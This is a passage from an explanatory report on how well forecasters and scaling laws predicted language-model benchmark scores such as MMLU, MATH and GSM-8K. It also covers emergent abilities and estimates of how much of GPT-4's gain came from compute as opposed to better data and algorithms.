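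Small prizes and software limits might explain some of the error, since the $5,000 prize per test came to about $80 per participant and the platform limited how wide a range forecasters could give. But Steinhardt also paid a separate group with a good track record about $2,500 to forecast MATH without those limits. The 50.3% reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026.

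Most of the surprise on MATH came from techniques that a forecast based only on model size would have missed. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical writing. Google prompted it to work step by step, collected many answers to each problem, and submitted the most common one. This voting added almost 17 points, while increasing the model from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters added only 7.

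Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (July 2022), weeks before OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 and seven months before the LessWrong post. He made two estimates for MMLU. The first relied on Google's Minerva, which was much better than Chinchilla at the science subjects that make up a third of the test. A model that combined their strengths would already get about 74%, and further improvements he considered likely brought this to 79%. The second estimate continued the recent trend at a slightly slower pace, which gave 85%. He settled on 82% after allowing for the chance that nobody would publish a better language model in time.

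| Forecast for June 2023, made in mid-2022 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus (a forecasting site that combines its users' predictions) | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| Actual best score | 69.6% | 86.4% |

GPT-4 set the MMLU record, and a fine-tuned version of it set the MATH record. Steinhardt's forecast implied about a third more wrong answers on MMLU than GPT-4 gave, and Hypermind's implied twice as many as GPT-4 gave. Hypermind's median was below the 74% that existing models could have reached together. Steinhardt had given about a one-in-three chance of an MMLU score at least as high as GPT-4's, so the result was well within the range he expected.

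Steinhardt later attributed most of the MMLU gain to scaling up, which he had predicted would be a major source. This is plausible, but OpenAI has disclosed too little about GPT-4 for anyone to check it. He guessed that about 11 points of the gain on MATH came from using a larger, better balanced model trained on more text, and about 8 from teaching it to write out solutions in steps. He thought GPT-4 lost about a point because its fine-tuning included less mathematical text than Minerva's.

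The blog post *gpt-4 prediction*, published before the release, argued that nobody could make numerical predictions about GPT-4 that were more than "trivially informed". Steinhardt's figures partly support this. He calculated that the best MMLU score was rising by about 1.2 points a month, and extending that line from Chinchilla's 67.5% in March 2022 gives 85.5% by the end of June 2023. That is closer to GPT-4's score than his own forecast or the LessWrong one, and it requires no knowledge of GPT-4. But extending the trend was itself a judgment, since Steinhardt and the Hypermind forecasters had the same history and expected progress to slow.

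### Gary Marcus's predictions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, expected GPT-4 to be impressive but still untrustworthy. He published seven predictions on Christmas Day 2022 in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. None of them includes a score, so his error can't be measured in points. Instead, we can ask whether each prediction, read in its ordinary sense, came true, and what would have counted as failure.

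| Marcus's prediction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 will make foolish mistakes that are hard to anticipate | Met | OpenAI itself said the model was not fully reliable. |
| It will solve many old test questions but reason unreliably about the physical, psychological and mathematical world | Met | Both halves came true, though the second has no threshold. |
| It will often make up facts, and users will easily get it to do so | Met | It still made up facts, but less often than GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's tests. |
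| Developers won't be able to connect its output reliably to other software | Unclear | Developers soon connected it to many programs, but "reliably" has no agreed level. |
| It won't be a general intelligence that can take on any task | Met | Hardly anyone disputes this, and the LessWrong forecaster also expected it. |
| Making it follow human values will remain an unsolved problem | Met | Users kept finding ways around its safeguards. |
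| Scaling alone won't produce trustworthy general intelligence | Unclear | GPT-4's results can't settle a claim about later systems. |

Gary Marcus expected the industry to move towards hybrids of language models and other methods, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is just a taste of a "monster" GPT-4 says Gary Marcus*.

Marcus therefore got five of seven predictions right and none clearly wrong, a better record than that of any numerical forecaster. But at least four of the five were also true of GPT-3.5, and they would have been true whether GPT-4 scored 75% or 95% on MMLU. They were good predictions about reliability, which the numerical forecasters made no predictions about, but they are barely relevant to how much a larger training run would improve test scores.

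The prediction about reasoning had a longer history. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had pointed out that new GPT models soon fixed most of the mistakes on Marcus's lists. Alexander reports in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022) that Marcus agreed the chance of a correct answer on any given example had probably gone up, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) tested GPT-4 on prompts that had tripped up earlier models, and it answered them correctly. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had included these examples in the training data. Another user reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which weakens that suspicion, although the sample is very small.

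The strongest support for Marcus on this point came from Arkoudas (2023). In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, he analysed GPT-4's answers to 21 new, varied reasoning problems and concluded that the model can't reason, though he called its improvement over GPT-3.5 "genuinely impressive". Twenty-one problems selected by one critic can show that GPT-4 fails in ways that a careful person would not, but not how often it fails or whether it fails less often than GPT-3.5.

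After the release, Marcus wrote in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures* (2023) that he was more convinced than before that GPT-4 was an "off-ramp" on the way to general intelligence. He also complained that nobody could anticipate which problems it would solve while OpenAI kept its training data secret. When he later reused his GPT-4 forecast for GPT-5, changing little except the name, he said he had been "right on the money" about GPT-4. That is mostly true of his predictions, though he had picked claims that were hard to get wrong.

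### Which way the errors ran

Every MMLU forecast above was too low, by ten points for Hypermind's 2022 forecast and by four to fourteen points for the 2023 forecasts. MATH forecasts were much too low in 2021 and about right a year later, when Steinhardt and Metaculus were slightly too high. Finnveden's curves were about right on average for older tests of reading and common sense, and slightly too high for tests about pronouns. The contest's forecast for images altered to fool a model was also too high. Forecasters therefore underestimated progress mainly on tests of academic knowledge and mathematics.

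The forecasters also made different mistakes on the two tests. On MMLU, the LessWrong forecaster linked loss to score reasonably well but underestimated how much OpenAI was willing to spend. On MATH, the contest's forecasters missed new methods that would have raised scores even without a larger model. Only the first mistake bears directly on scaling forecasts, because a scaling formula takes compute as an input and does not predict how much a company will buy.

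Some of the pattern may reflect which forecasts people remember. Steinhardt chose MATH and MMLU because models were bad at them, which left more room for scores to beat forecasts than to fall short. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus that found weak, inconclusive evidence of the opposite bias, towards expecting faster progress than occurred.

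Forecasters did better once they had more practice. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. The median forecast for OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, was 60%, and the actual result was 72.6%. The forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. The large errors were still underestimates, but the typical forecast was far closer than those from 2021.

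## Have other researchers been able to predict large models from small ones?

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, but several groups have tried the same kind of forecast on open models. Their forecasts of loss have mostly worked. Their forecasts of test scores have worked over smaller increases in scale than OpenAI reported, and better for averages over many tests than for single tests.

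### The GPT-4 formula on open models

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They fitted a formula like OpenAI's to Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published many checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), so the data covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. Each model attempted 128 randomly chosen problems from GSM-8K and 128 from MATH, the contest mathematics problems on which forecasters had underestimated progress in 2021.

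The formula relates a benchmark's pass rate to training compute C:

−log(pass rate) = E + A / C^α

E, A and α are fitted constants. OpenAI's version had no E, which plays the same role as irreducible loss in the loss formulas. If E is 2, the pass rate can never exceed e^−2, or about 14%, however much compute the developer uses.

To test the formula, Schaeffer and colleagues used it to forecast the pass rate of their model with the most training compute, which had 12 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. They fitted the constants only to models trained with less compute, then compared the forecast with the real pass rate. They repeated the test with different limits on the training compute of the models in the fit.

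On GSM-8K, the forecast was reliable only if the largest model used to fit it had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. OpenAI reports success with a thousandth of the target's compute. Within the reliable range, the forecast of −log(pass rate) was off by about 10%. For a model that solves 10% of the problems, an error of that size puts the forecast between about 8% and 13%.

These figures are for models that get either one or 100 attempts at each problem and pass if any attempt is right. Extra attempts make weak skills easier to detect. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries on average, its chance of passing is 1% with one attempt and 63% with 100. With 10,000 attempts, the models in the fit had to be closer to the target, within a factor of about 30, and the relative error was larger. The larger error matters less than it seems, because pass rates on GSM-8K are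 close to 100% with that many attempts. If the true rate were 95%, a forecast that doubled the correct −log(pass rate) would still give 90%.

The number of attempts also changed the shape of the curve. On GSM-8K, E fell from about 2 with one attempt to almost 0 with 100, and α rose from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.38 with 10,000. Ten times more compute removes 24% of the part of −log(pass rate) above E when α is 0.12, and 58% when α is 0.38.

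The fitted ceiling of 14% for a single attempt applies to one training recipe over one range of compute, not to language models in general. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM-8K, though its pretraining included similar problems. Other fitted constants may not hold outside the conditions they were fitted to either.

### Predicting from worked solutions

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried replacing compute with the probability a model assigns to the correct worked solution that the benchmark supplies for each problem. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign the supplied solution a fairly high probability, so this measure is informative about models whose pass rate is close to zero.

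For GSM-8K, the constants in this formula barely changed even when the largest model in the fit used about 100,000 times less compute than the target. The constants in the compute formula were stable only when the gap was within a factor of 30 to 300. The steadier constants did not produce better forecasts of the largest model's pass rate, and the two formulas did about equally well, so this was not a successful forecast over five orders of magnitude. A forecaster would also need to know the probability the large model will assign to the solutions once trained, which must itself be extrapolated.

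The advantage disappeared on MATH, where the exponent in the compute formula was stable over three orders of magnitude, while the exponent in the worked-solution formula was stable over only two. Schaeffer and colleagues don't know why the results differ between the benchmarks. They tested only one family of models, so it is also unclear which result is more typical.

### Why OpenAI's forecast may have reached further

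Training the Pythia target, the largest model in this study, took 2.16 × 10²² FLOP. That is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and about as much as the largest of the small models in OpenAI's programming forecast. Compared with OpenAI, Schaeffer and colleagues were therefore extrapolating from much weaker models, many of which could solve almost nothing.

OpenAI also averaged the negative logarithms of the problems' pass rates, while Schaeffer and colleagues averaged the pass rates first and then took the negative logarithm. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, and a larger model raises the 1% to 10%. OpenAI's measure falls by about half, from 2.36 to 1.20. The other measure falls only from 0.79 to 0.69, because it depends mostly on the easy problem. OpenAI's measure therefore responds more to early progress on hard problems, but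 it requires every problem to have a pass rate above zero. To meet this condition, OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, and it grouped the rest by difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues think such sorting may improve forecasts, but left it for later work.

The way Pythia's developers divided compute between parameters and tokens may also have made forecasting harder. They trained even the 14-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, or about 21,000 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's 2022 advice works out to roughly 20. This wasted much of the small models' compute, which distorts any formula that uses compute as its only input. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that their compute formula follows from one with separate terms for parameters and tokens if the developer divides compute optimally. But the formula with separate terms, which allows for a poor division, needed models almost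 as close to the target, so the imbalance probably explains only part of the difference.

Small models are also sensitive to their training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law for loss to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 combinations the law appeared but was imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

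This happens because good settings are rarer for small models. About 8% of random combinations brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, against 28% for a 134-million-parameter model. Four random tries would therefore find a good combination 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger. With too few tries, small models look worse than they should by an irregular amount, so a curve fitted to their results gives wrong predictions for larger models. OpenAI had rebuilt its training system to behave the same way at every size, and its small models were far larger than these. That is probably the best explanation for why it could predict across a larger gap in size, although nobody can confirm it without OpenAI's settings.

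### Do abilities emerge suddenly?

A pass rate near zero is hard to forecast from because it may soon rise or may stay there. Jason Wei made this problem famous in a 2022 paper on "emergent abilities". According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, the paper counts an ability as emergent if models perform at random up to a certain scale and then do much better than chance. These abilities include multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples, and specialized coding tasks. If abilities often appear this way, developers can't tell from small models what a large one will do.

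Rylan Schaeffer, who later led the Pythia study, argued with colleagues in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Exact-match scoring, for example, gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, a model's loss on each token halves whenever compute grows tenfold, and its chance of getting one token right doesn't depend on the others. The results are then as follows.

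| Relative compute | Loss per token | Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The loss and the chance of getting one token right improve steadily from the first row, but a researcher who scores only complete answers on a 100-question test will see almost none correct until the third or fourth row. The model in the second row would need about 3,000 attempts to get one answer right. Taking the logarithm makes the improvement steady again, because −log(chance of all ten) is ten times the loss per token.

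Multiple-choice tests can hide progress too. If a model gives the right option a probability of 24% and the most likely wrong option 25%, it gets the question wrong. Raising the right option to 26% makes the answer correct, though the model has hardly changed.

The scoring argument explains many jumps but not all. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that abilities appear when pretraining loss falls to a certain level, and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). They proposed defining an emergent ability by loss instead of model size, as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. The 2025 paper also quotes other researchers who attribute apparent emergence to a mixture of learning from examples in the prompt, memorization and knowledge of language.

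*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it grows smoothly under a finer measure. The answer depends on why one is asking. A user who needs complete answers gets little from the model in the third row and a lot from the one in the fifth. A developer can forecast that change by measuring the probability of each token, but not by looking only at finished answers. Where the finer measure also jumps, as Du and colleagues report, neither method would have forecast the change.

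### Predicting a model from other models' scores

Researchers can also forecast by looking for patterns across many existing models. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models in six families, including GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM. They trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family and number of parameters, the task, and the number of solved examples in the prompt.

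When Ye and colleagues hid a random selection of results, the network explained over 95% of the variation in scores, with a typical error under five points. This test was fairly easy, because a network trained on a model's score on a task with one example and with three can easily predict the score with two. When they hid all of a model family's results on whole sets of tasks, the network explained 86% of the variation. Results for larger models were also harder to predict, which is a problem for forecasting the next large model.

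The network predicted emergent tasks almost as well as other tasks, explaining 94% of the variation in the former and 95% in the latter. One of the most predictable was an arithmetic task known for a sudden jump in performance. Ye and colleagues suggest that the network's training data already included the jump, either in other model families or with a different number of examples in the prompt. Such data helps predict when a second developer's model will gain an ability, but not when any model will first gain it.

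In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analyzed 77 base models from 21 families. Three numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores on standard benchmarks. The first, roughly general ability, explained nearly 80% by itself, and the other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming. Within a family, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute.

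Ruan and colleagues then fitted S-shaped curves that predict a model's score on a new task from these three numbers. For most tasks, they fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (a Meta model trained with 8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and tested them on 30 larger models. The tasks included three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian, all of which Wei's 2022 paper had listed as emergent. The curves often located the point where performance starts to rise sharply, even when fitted only to models that did slightly better than chance. Ruan and colleagues argue that earlier studies saw sudden jumps partly because they had about five models spread over many orders of magnitude, too few to show a steep but smooth curve.

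Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions were accurate for the emergent tasks. Few studies in this field have fixed their formulas before testing them on new models. But the method takes a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks as its input, so using it before the model exists requires forecasting those scores first. Ruan and colleagues used it to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent (a program that carries out tasks over many steps) from weaker models, but they already knew GPT-4's scores on MMLU, HumanEval and the other benchmarks. When they used training compute as the input instead, predictions for the emergent tasks were much worse, probably because the model families differed in how efficiently they used compute.

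*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that post-training on test tasks can make scores seem more predictable than they are. Ruan and colleagues avoided most of this problem in their emergent-task tests by using only base models, but their agent predictions used post-trained models.

### From compute to a benchmark score

To forecast a benchmark score before training a model, researchers need a formula that predicts the score from training compute. In a 2024 study of benchmark predictability, David Owen fitted S-shaped curves to scores against the logarithm of compute, using public models from several families. That same year, Meta's Llama 3 team first forecast the probability its models would give to the right option on multiple-choice questions, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that probability into a score.

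Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that errors build up in the two-step method because any mistake in the probability carries over to the score. The method also needs a fixed set of options, which programming problems don't have. In their experiments at Apple, predicting the score directly from compute worked better.

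They used the same formula as OpenAI, with no floor, but applied it to the overall score on each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at several ratios of tokens to parameters, but based these forecasts on runs with 20 tokens per parameter. They found the learning rate on a small model and transferred it to larger ones with a form of µP. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, leaving out any that scored within five points of guessing, and forecast the results of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute.

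Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 points. It was 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 1.7 on HumanEval, but 5.6 on GSM-8K. A more complicated formula that allows the trend to bend had an average error of 2.5 points. Each formula was more accurate on six of the benchmarks, so neither curve shape is clearly correct, and the choice would matter more when extrapolating further.

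Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tested a longer extrapolation. They used the first 80,000 pretraining steps of a single open model, OLMo-3-7B, to forecast its scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. Across ten benchmarks, the average error was 5.5 points for a curve based on compute, like Owen's, and 5.9 points for one based on loss on web text.

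Patel and colleagues' own method had an average error of 2.4 points. Like the worked-solution formula tested on Pythia, it uses a model's word-by-word predictions on a good solution that someone else has written. They calculated 80 statistics, such as how often the solution's next word was among the model's top five predictions, and chose among them by testing which best forecast later results within the early part of the run. The method was the most accurate on five of the ten benchmarks, including MMLU, where its error was 0.1 points, compared with 5.8 for forecasting from compute. But on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the compute forecast was almost exactly right and the new method was off by 6.9. The test covered only one model and ten benchmarks, so the ranking of the methods could change elsewhere.

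The table compares these forecasts with OpenAI's. The stretch is the compute of the forecast model divided by the compute of the largest model in the fit.

| Forecast | Stretch | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues, 12 benchmarks | up to 6.7× | 2.0 points on average |
| Patel and colleagues, ten benchmarks, from worked solutions | 18× | 2.4 points on average |
| The same benchmarks, from compute | 18× | 5.5 points on average |
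| Schaeffer and colleagues, GSM-8K, one attempt | reliable up to about 100× | about 10% of −log(pass rate) |
| OpenAI, one group of HumanEval problems | at least 1,000× | small on a graph, no figure published |

The studies measure different things, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But OpenAI's extrapolation is ten times longer than the best public one with a similar formula, and nobody outside the company has reproduced it.

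### Loss, averages and single tasks

Loss has proved the most predictable quantity, followed by averages over many tasks, and single tasks are the least predictable. Samir Gadre and colleagues reported in 2024 that the logarithm of the average error across many tasks falls almost linearly as loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho (*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, 2025) looked separately at the 46 tasks in that study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically, or showed no trend.

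An average over many tasks is easier to predict than the score on a single task, for two reasons. First, random errors partly cancel. If each of 46 tasks strays from its trend by a random six points, their average strays by less than one point. Second, sudden jumps on individual tasks blend into a smooth trend. If 100 tasks each go from unsolved to solved all at once, at points spread evenly over five orders of magnitude of compute, their average rises by a steady 20 points for every tenfold increase. However, the average can't be used to predict which tasks the next model will solve.

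The 39% counts only tasks that followed a simple formula closely, so it excludes tasks with a sudden breakthrough, even if an S-shaped curve could describe them afterwards. The trends also changed with details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell irregularly in Gadre's data but followed a clean trend in data from another group, which used a different number of answer options. Nicholas Lourie and his co-authors therefore recommend that developers check for a trend in their own setup before relying on one.

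Predicting a model's loss helps predict its abilities only if the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities when they share their pretraining data, even if their size, architecture and settings differ. The link is weak when the data differs. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 open models from six families by loss on web text and compared the ranking with scores on hard reasoning tests. The correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings, while a combination of their worked-solution statistics reached 0.81. A developer can use loss to compare two sizes of the same model, but it is a poor guide to whether a new training recipe will produce a model that reasons better.

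More flexible methods have made predictions for single tasks more accurate. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on the results of open models and used it to extend each task's curve. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped formulas, and it also worked for model families and tasks it had not seen. However, the method has only been tested on models that had already been trained and released. It has not yet been tested on forecasting a run larger than any the developer has done before, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

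## How much of the gain came from more compute, and how much from better data and methods?

Forecasts like OpenAI's hold data and methods fixed and change only the size of the training run. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI changed all three, and it published neither GPT-4's methods nor its dataset. Properly separating the effects would require a model that combines GPT-3's data and methods with GPT-4's compute, or the reverse, and no such model is public. Outsiders have to infer the split from the few data changes OpenAI has disclosed, from other companies' models that used about as much compute as GPT-3, and from estimates of how quickly data and methods improve across the industry.

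### Code and practice problems in the training data

Code is the clearest case of a gain that came from data, since Codex far outscored GPT-3 on HumanEval with a fraction of its parameters. Chen and colleagues made Codex by further training an existing language model on about 100 billion tokens of public code. If that model had already trained on 300 billion tokens of text, as the GPT-3 models had, the two stages together took about 2.9 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of GPT-3's compute.

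OpenAI has never said what share of the training data for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 was code, so nobody outside the company can say how much of GPT-4's 67% score on HumanEval came from more code and how much from a larger training run.

To improve GPT-4's mathematical reasoning, OpenAI mixed problems from the training sets of GSM-8K and MATH into the pretraining data, holding back a portion of them. The two training sets contain about 15,000 problems with worked solutions. At 300 tokens each, that is 4.5 million tokens, or about one in three million of the pretraining tokens if the leaked total of 13 trillion is right. The problems added almost no compute, so counting only FLOP would leave them out of an account of GPT-4's progress.

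GSM-8K practice problems in GPT-4's training data may have mattered a lot for its score on that benchmark. Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot testing, but they can also train it on the benchmark's practice problems first. Although OpenAI confirmed that the GSM-8K test questions were not in the training data, it recommends treating GPT-4's score as "something in-between true few-shot transfer and full benchmark-specific tuning".

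In OpenAI's own table of results, the best few-shot score by another company's model was 58.8%, and the best score with benchmark-specific training was 87.3%. The higher score came from a version of Chinchilla that DeepMind had trained on problems like those in the benchmark and paired with a second model to choose among its answers. GPT-4 scored 92.0%, which is 33 points above the best few-shot score but less than five above the tuned Chinchilla, whose pretraining took only about a thirty-sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute.

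The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4, which had no second model to pick its answers and for which the practice problems were only a tiny part of the training data. But it still makes the 35-point rise on GSM-8K from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 poor evidence about scale. MMLU is a better measure, since OpenAI doesn't report mixing practice problems from it into GPT-4's training data.

Google made a broader claim for data in its 2023 report on PaLM 2. The largest PaLM 2 model was much smaller than the largest PaLM model but performed better, which Google attributed to careful data selection and a more efficient architecture and training objective. However, PaLM 2 also used more training compute. The report suggests that parameter count is a poor measure of a model's quality, but it doesn't isolate the effect of data any better than OpenAI's results do.

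### What later recipes achieve with GPT-3's compute

A more direct test is to compare GPT-3 with newer models that used roughly as much compute. Any difference must come from data and methods. Meta's open Llama models are useful for this because Meta published their parameter counts and the number of training tokens. For Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the rule of six gives 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta reported the Llama scores in the table, which are for base models.

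| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute, as a multiple of GPT-3's | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1 | 43.9% |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.9 | 67.6% |
| LLaMA 33B | February 2023 | 33 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.9 | 57.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | July 2023 | 13 billion | 2 trillion | 0.5 | 53.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 2.3 | 66.6% |
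| GPT-4 | March 2023 | not published | not published | about 70 | 86.4% |

Llama 2 13B scored ten points higher than GPT-3 with half the compute. Llama 3 8B scored 23 points higher than GPT-3 with 1/22 of the parameters, but it used more than twice GPT-3's compute.

To compare the models at equal compute, we need to know how much MMLU scores improve when only compute changes. The Llama 2 family gives an estimate, because Meta trained all its sizes on the same 2 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.7% and the 70-billion one scored 69.7%, a gain of 24 points for ten times the compute. At that rate, with GPT-3's compute, LLaMA 33B would score about 59%, Chinchilla 61% and Llama 3 8B 58%.

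Better data and methods added about 14 to 17 points at GPT-3's compute, a third to two-fifths of the 42.5-point gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The other 25 to 28 points came from the extra compute and from anything in OpenAI's data and methods that these models lacked.

This split is rough for several reasons. Only Chinchilla came out before OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, and Llama 3's recipe is about 20 months newer than GPT-4's, so it may include improvements that OpenAI didn't have in 2022. OpenAI may also have had unpublished improvements of its own. Some MMLU questions could have been in the later models' training data, but not in GPT-3's. The split also depends on the order of the comparison, because scores flatten as they approach 100% and whichever change we count first tends to account for more of the gain. There is no GPT-4-sized model with GPT-3's recipe to test the other order.

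The recipe's contribution can also be expressed in compute instead of points. At 24 points per tenfold increase in compute, 14 to 17 points are equivalent to about four to five times more compute. The Llama 3 family implies a larger multiple. Its 70-billion-parameter model scored 79.5% with almost nine times the compute of the 8-billion one, a rate of only about 14 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, GPT-3 would have needed far more compute to match Llama 3 8B, and the newer recipe's advantage becomes a factor of about 20. The same scores can thus imply a fourfold or a twentyfold improvement, depending on which model family is used to measure the effect of compute.

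### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a better recipe needs to reach the same performance. If a new recipe matches an old one with half the compute, it is twice as efficient. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, so a run with ten times the compute and twice the efficiency has 20 times the effective compute.

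Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the standard estimate. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, on text from Wikipedia and on the Penn Treebank, a much older collection of English text. They then fitted a formula like DeepMind's, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D, with one change. They replaced N and D by "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar:

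effective parameters = N × e^(at)
effective data = D × e^(bt)

Here t is the time in years, and a and b are fitted rates of improvement. If a 2022 model has a lower loss than the formula gives for a 2018 model of the same size and data, a and b account for the difference. Compute is proportional to N × D, so a + b is the rate at which effective compute grows for a fixed compute budget.

The paper's central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement per year. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from a 6.3-fold to a 1.8-fold improvement per year. Combining the ten best-fitting versions of the formula gives a similar central estimate of 7.8 months but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

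The fit behind this estimate excludes GPT-4 because it uses only models with a known parameter count and dataset size. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also can't tell whether a newer model needs less data because its data is better or because its algorithms learn more from each token, so their "algorithmic" progress includes better data. Bigger training runs and better recipes tended to arrive together, so any statistical fit will have trouble separating their effects. Adding code or worked mathematics to the training data may also greatly improve a model's scores on coding and mathematics tests without improving its loss on encyclopedia articles.

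A second estimate uses benchmark scores instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model. The work came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They related capability to training compute with a simple formula:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The constant k measures how much extra compute helps, and b rises as recipes improve. Estimating k requires models of different sizes with the same recipe, and only three families, all from Meta, had enough data. The estimate of how fast b rose comes from the most capable models. The yearly efficiency gain is e raised to the power of (yearly rise in b ÷ k).

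| Family used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |
| Average k | 0.168 | 6× | 1–50× across the families |

The Llama 3.1 row has the same problem as the MMLU comparison above. Compute seems to help less in that family, so the formula attributes more of the industry's progress to recipes. Ho, Denain and colleagues trust that family less than the others but found no strong reason to drop it. Without it, the estimate would be four to five times a year, not far above the 2024 figure.

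Outside these two studies, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three estimated halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Their agreement is less impressive than it looks, because only the 8-month figure is based on loss. The 6-month figure is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the 7½-month figure comes from a study of falling prices. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten.

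### Splitting GPT-4's gain in effective compute

These rates allow a rough split between the gains from compute and from better recipes. About 2.3 years passed between the publication of GPT-3 and the end of GPT-4's pretraining. If efficiency improved threefold each year, better recipes multiplied effective compute by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. Training compute grew by a factor of about 70, so effective compute grew by a factor of 70 × 12.5, or about 880.

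Because the two factors multiply, a fair way to divide the credit is to compare their logarithms. Compute's factor of 70 is 1.85 orders of magnitude, and the factor of 12.5 from better data and methods is 1.10, so compute's share of the total is 63%.

| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Gain over 2.3 years | Growth in effective compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | Slow end of the 2024 estimate | 3.9× | 270× | 76% |
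| 3× | Near the center of the 2024 estimate | 12.5× | 880× | 63% |
| 6× | Center of the 2025 estimate | 62× | 4,300× | 51% |
| 20× | Llama 3.1 family alone | 980× | 69,000× | 38% |

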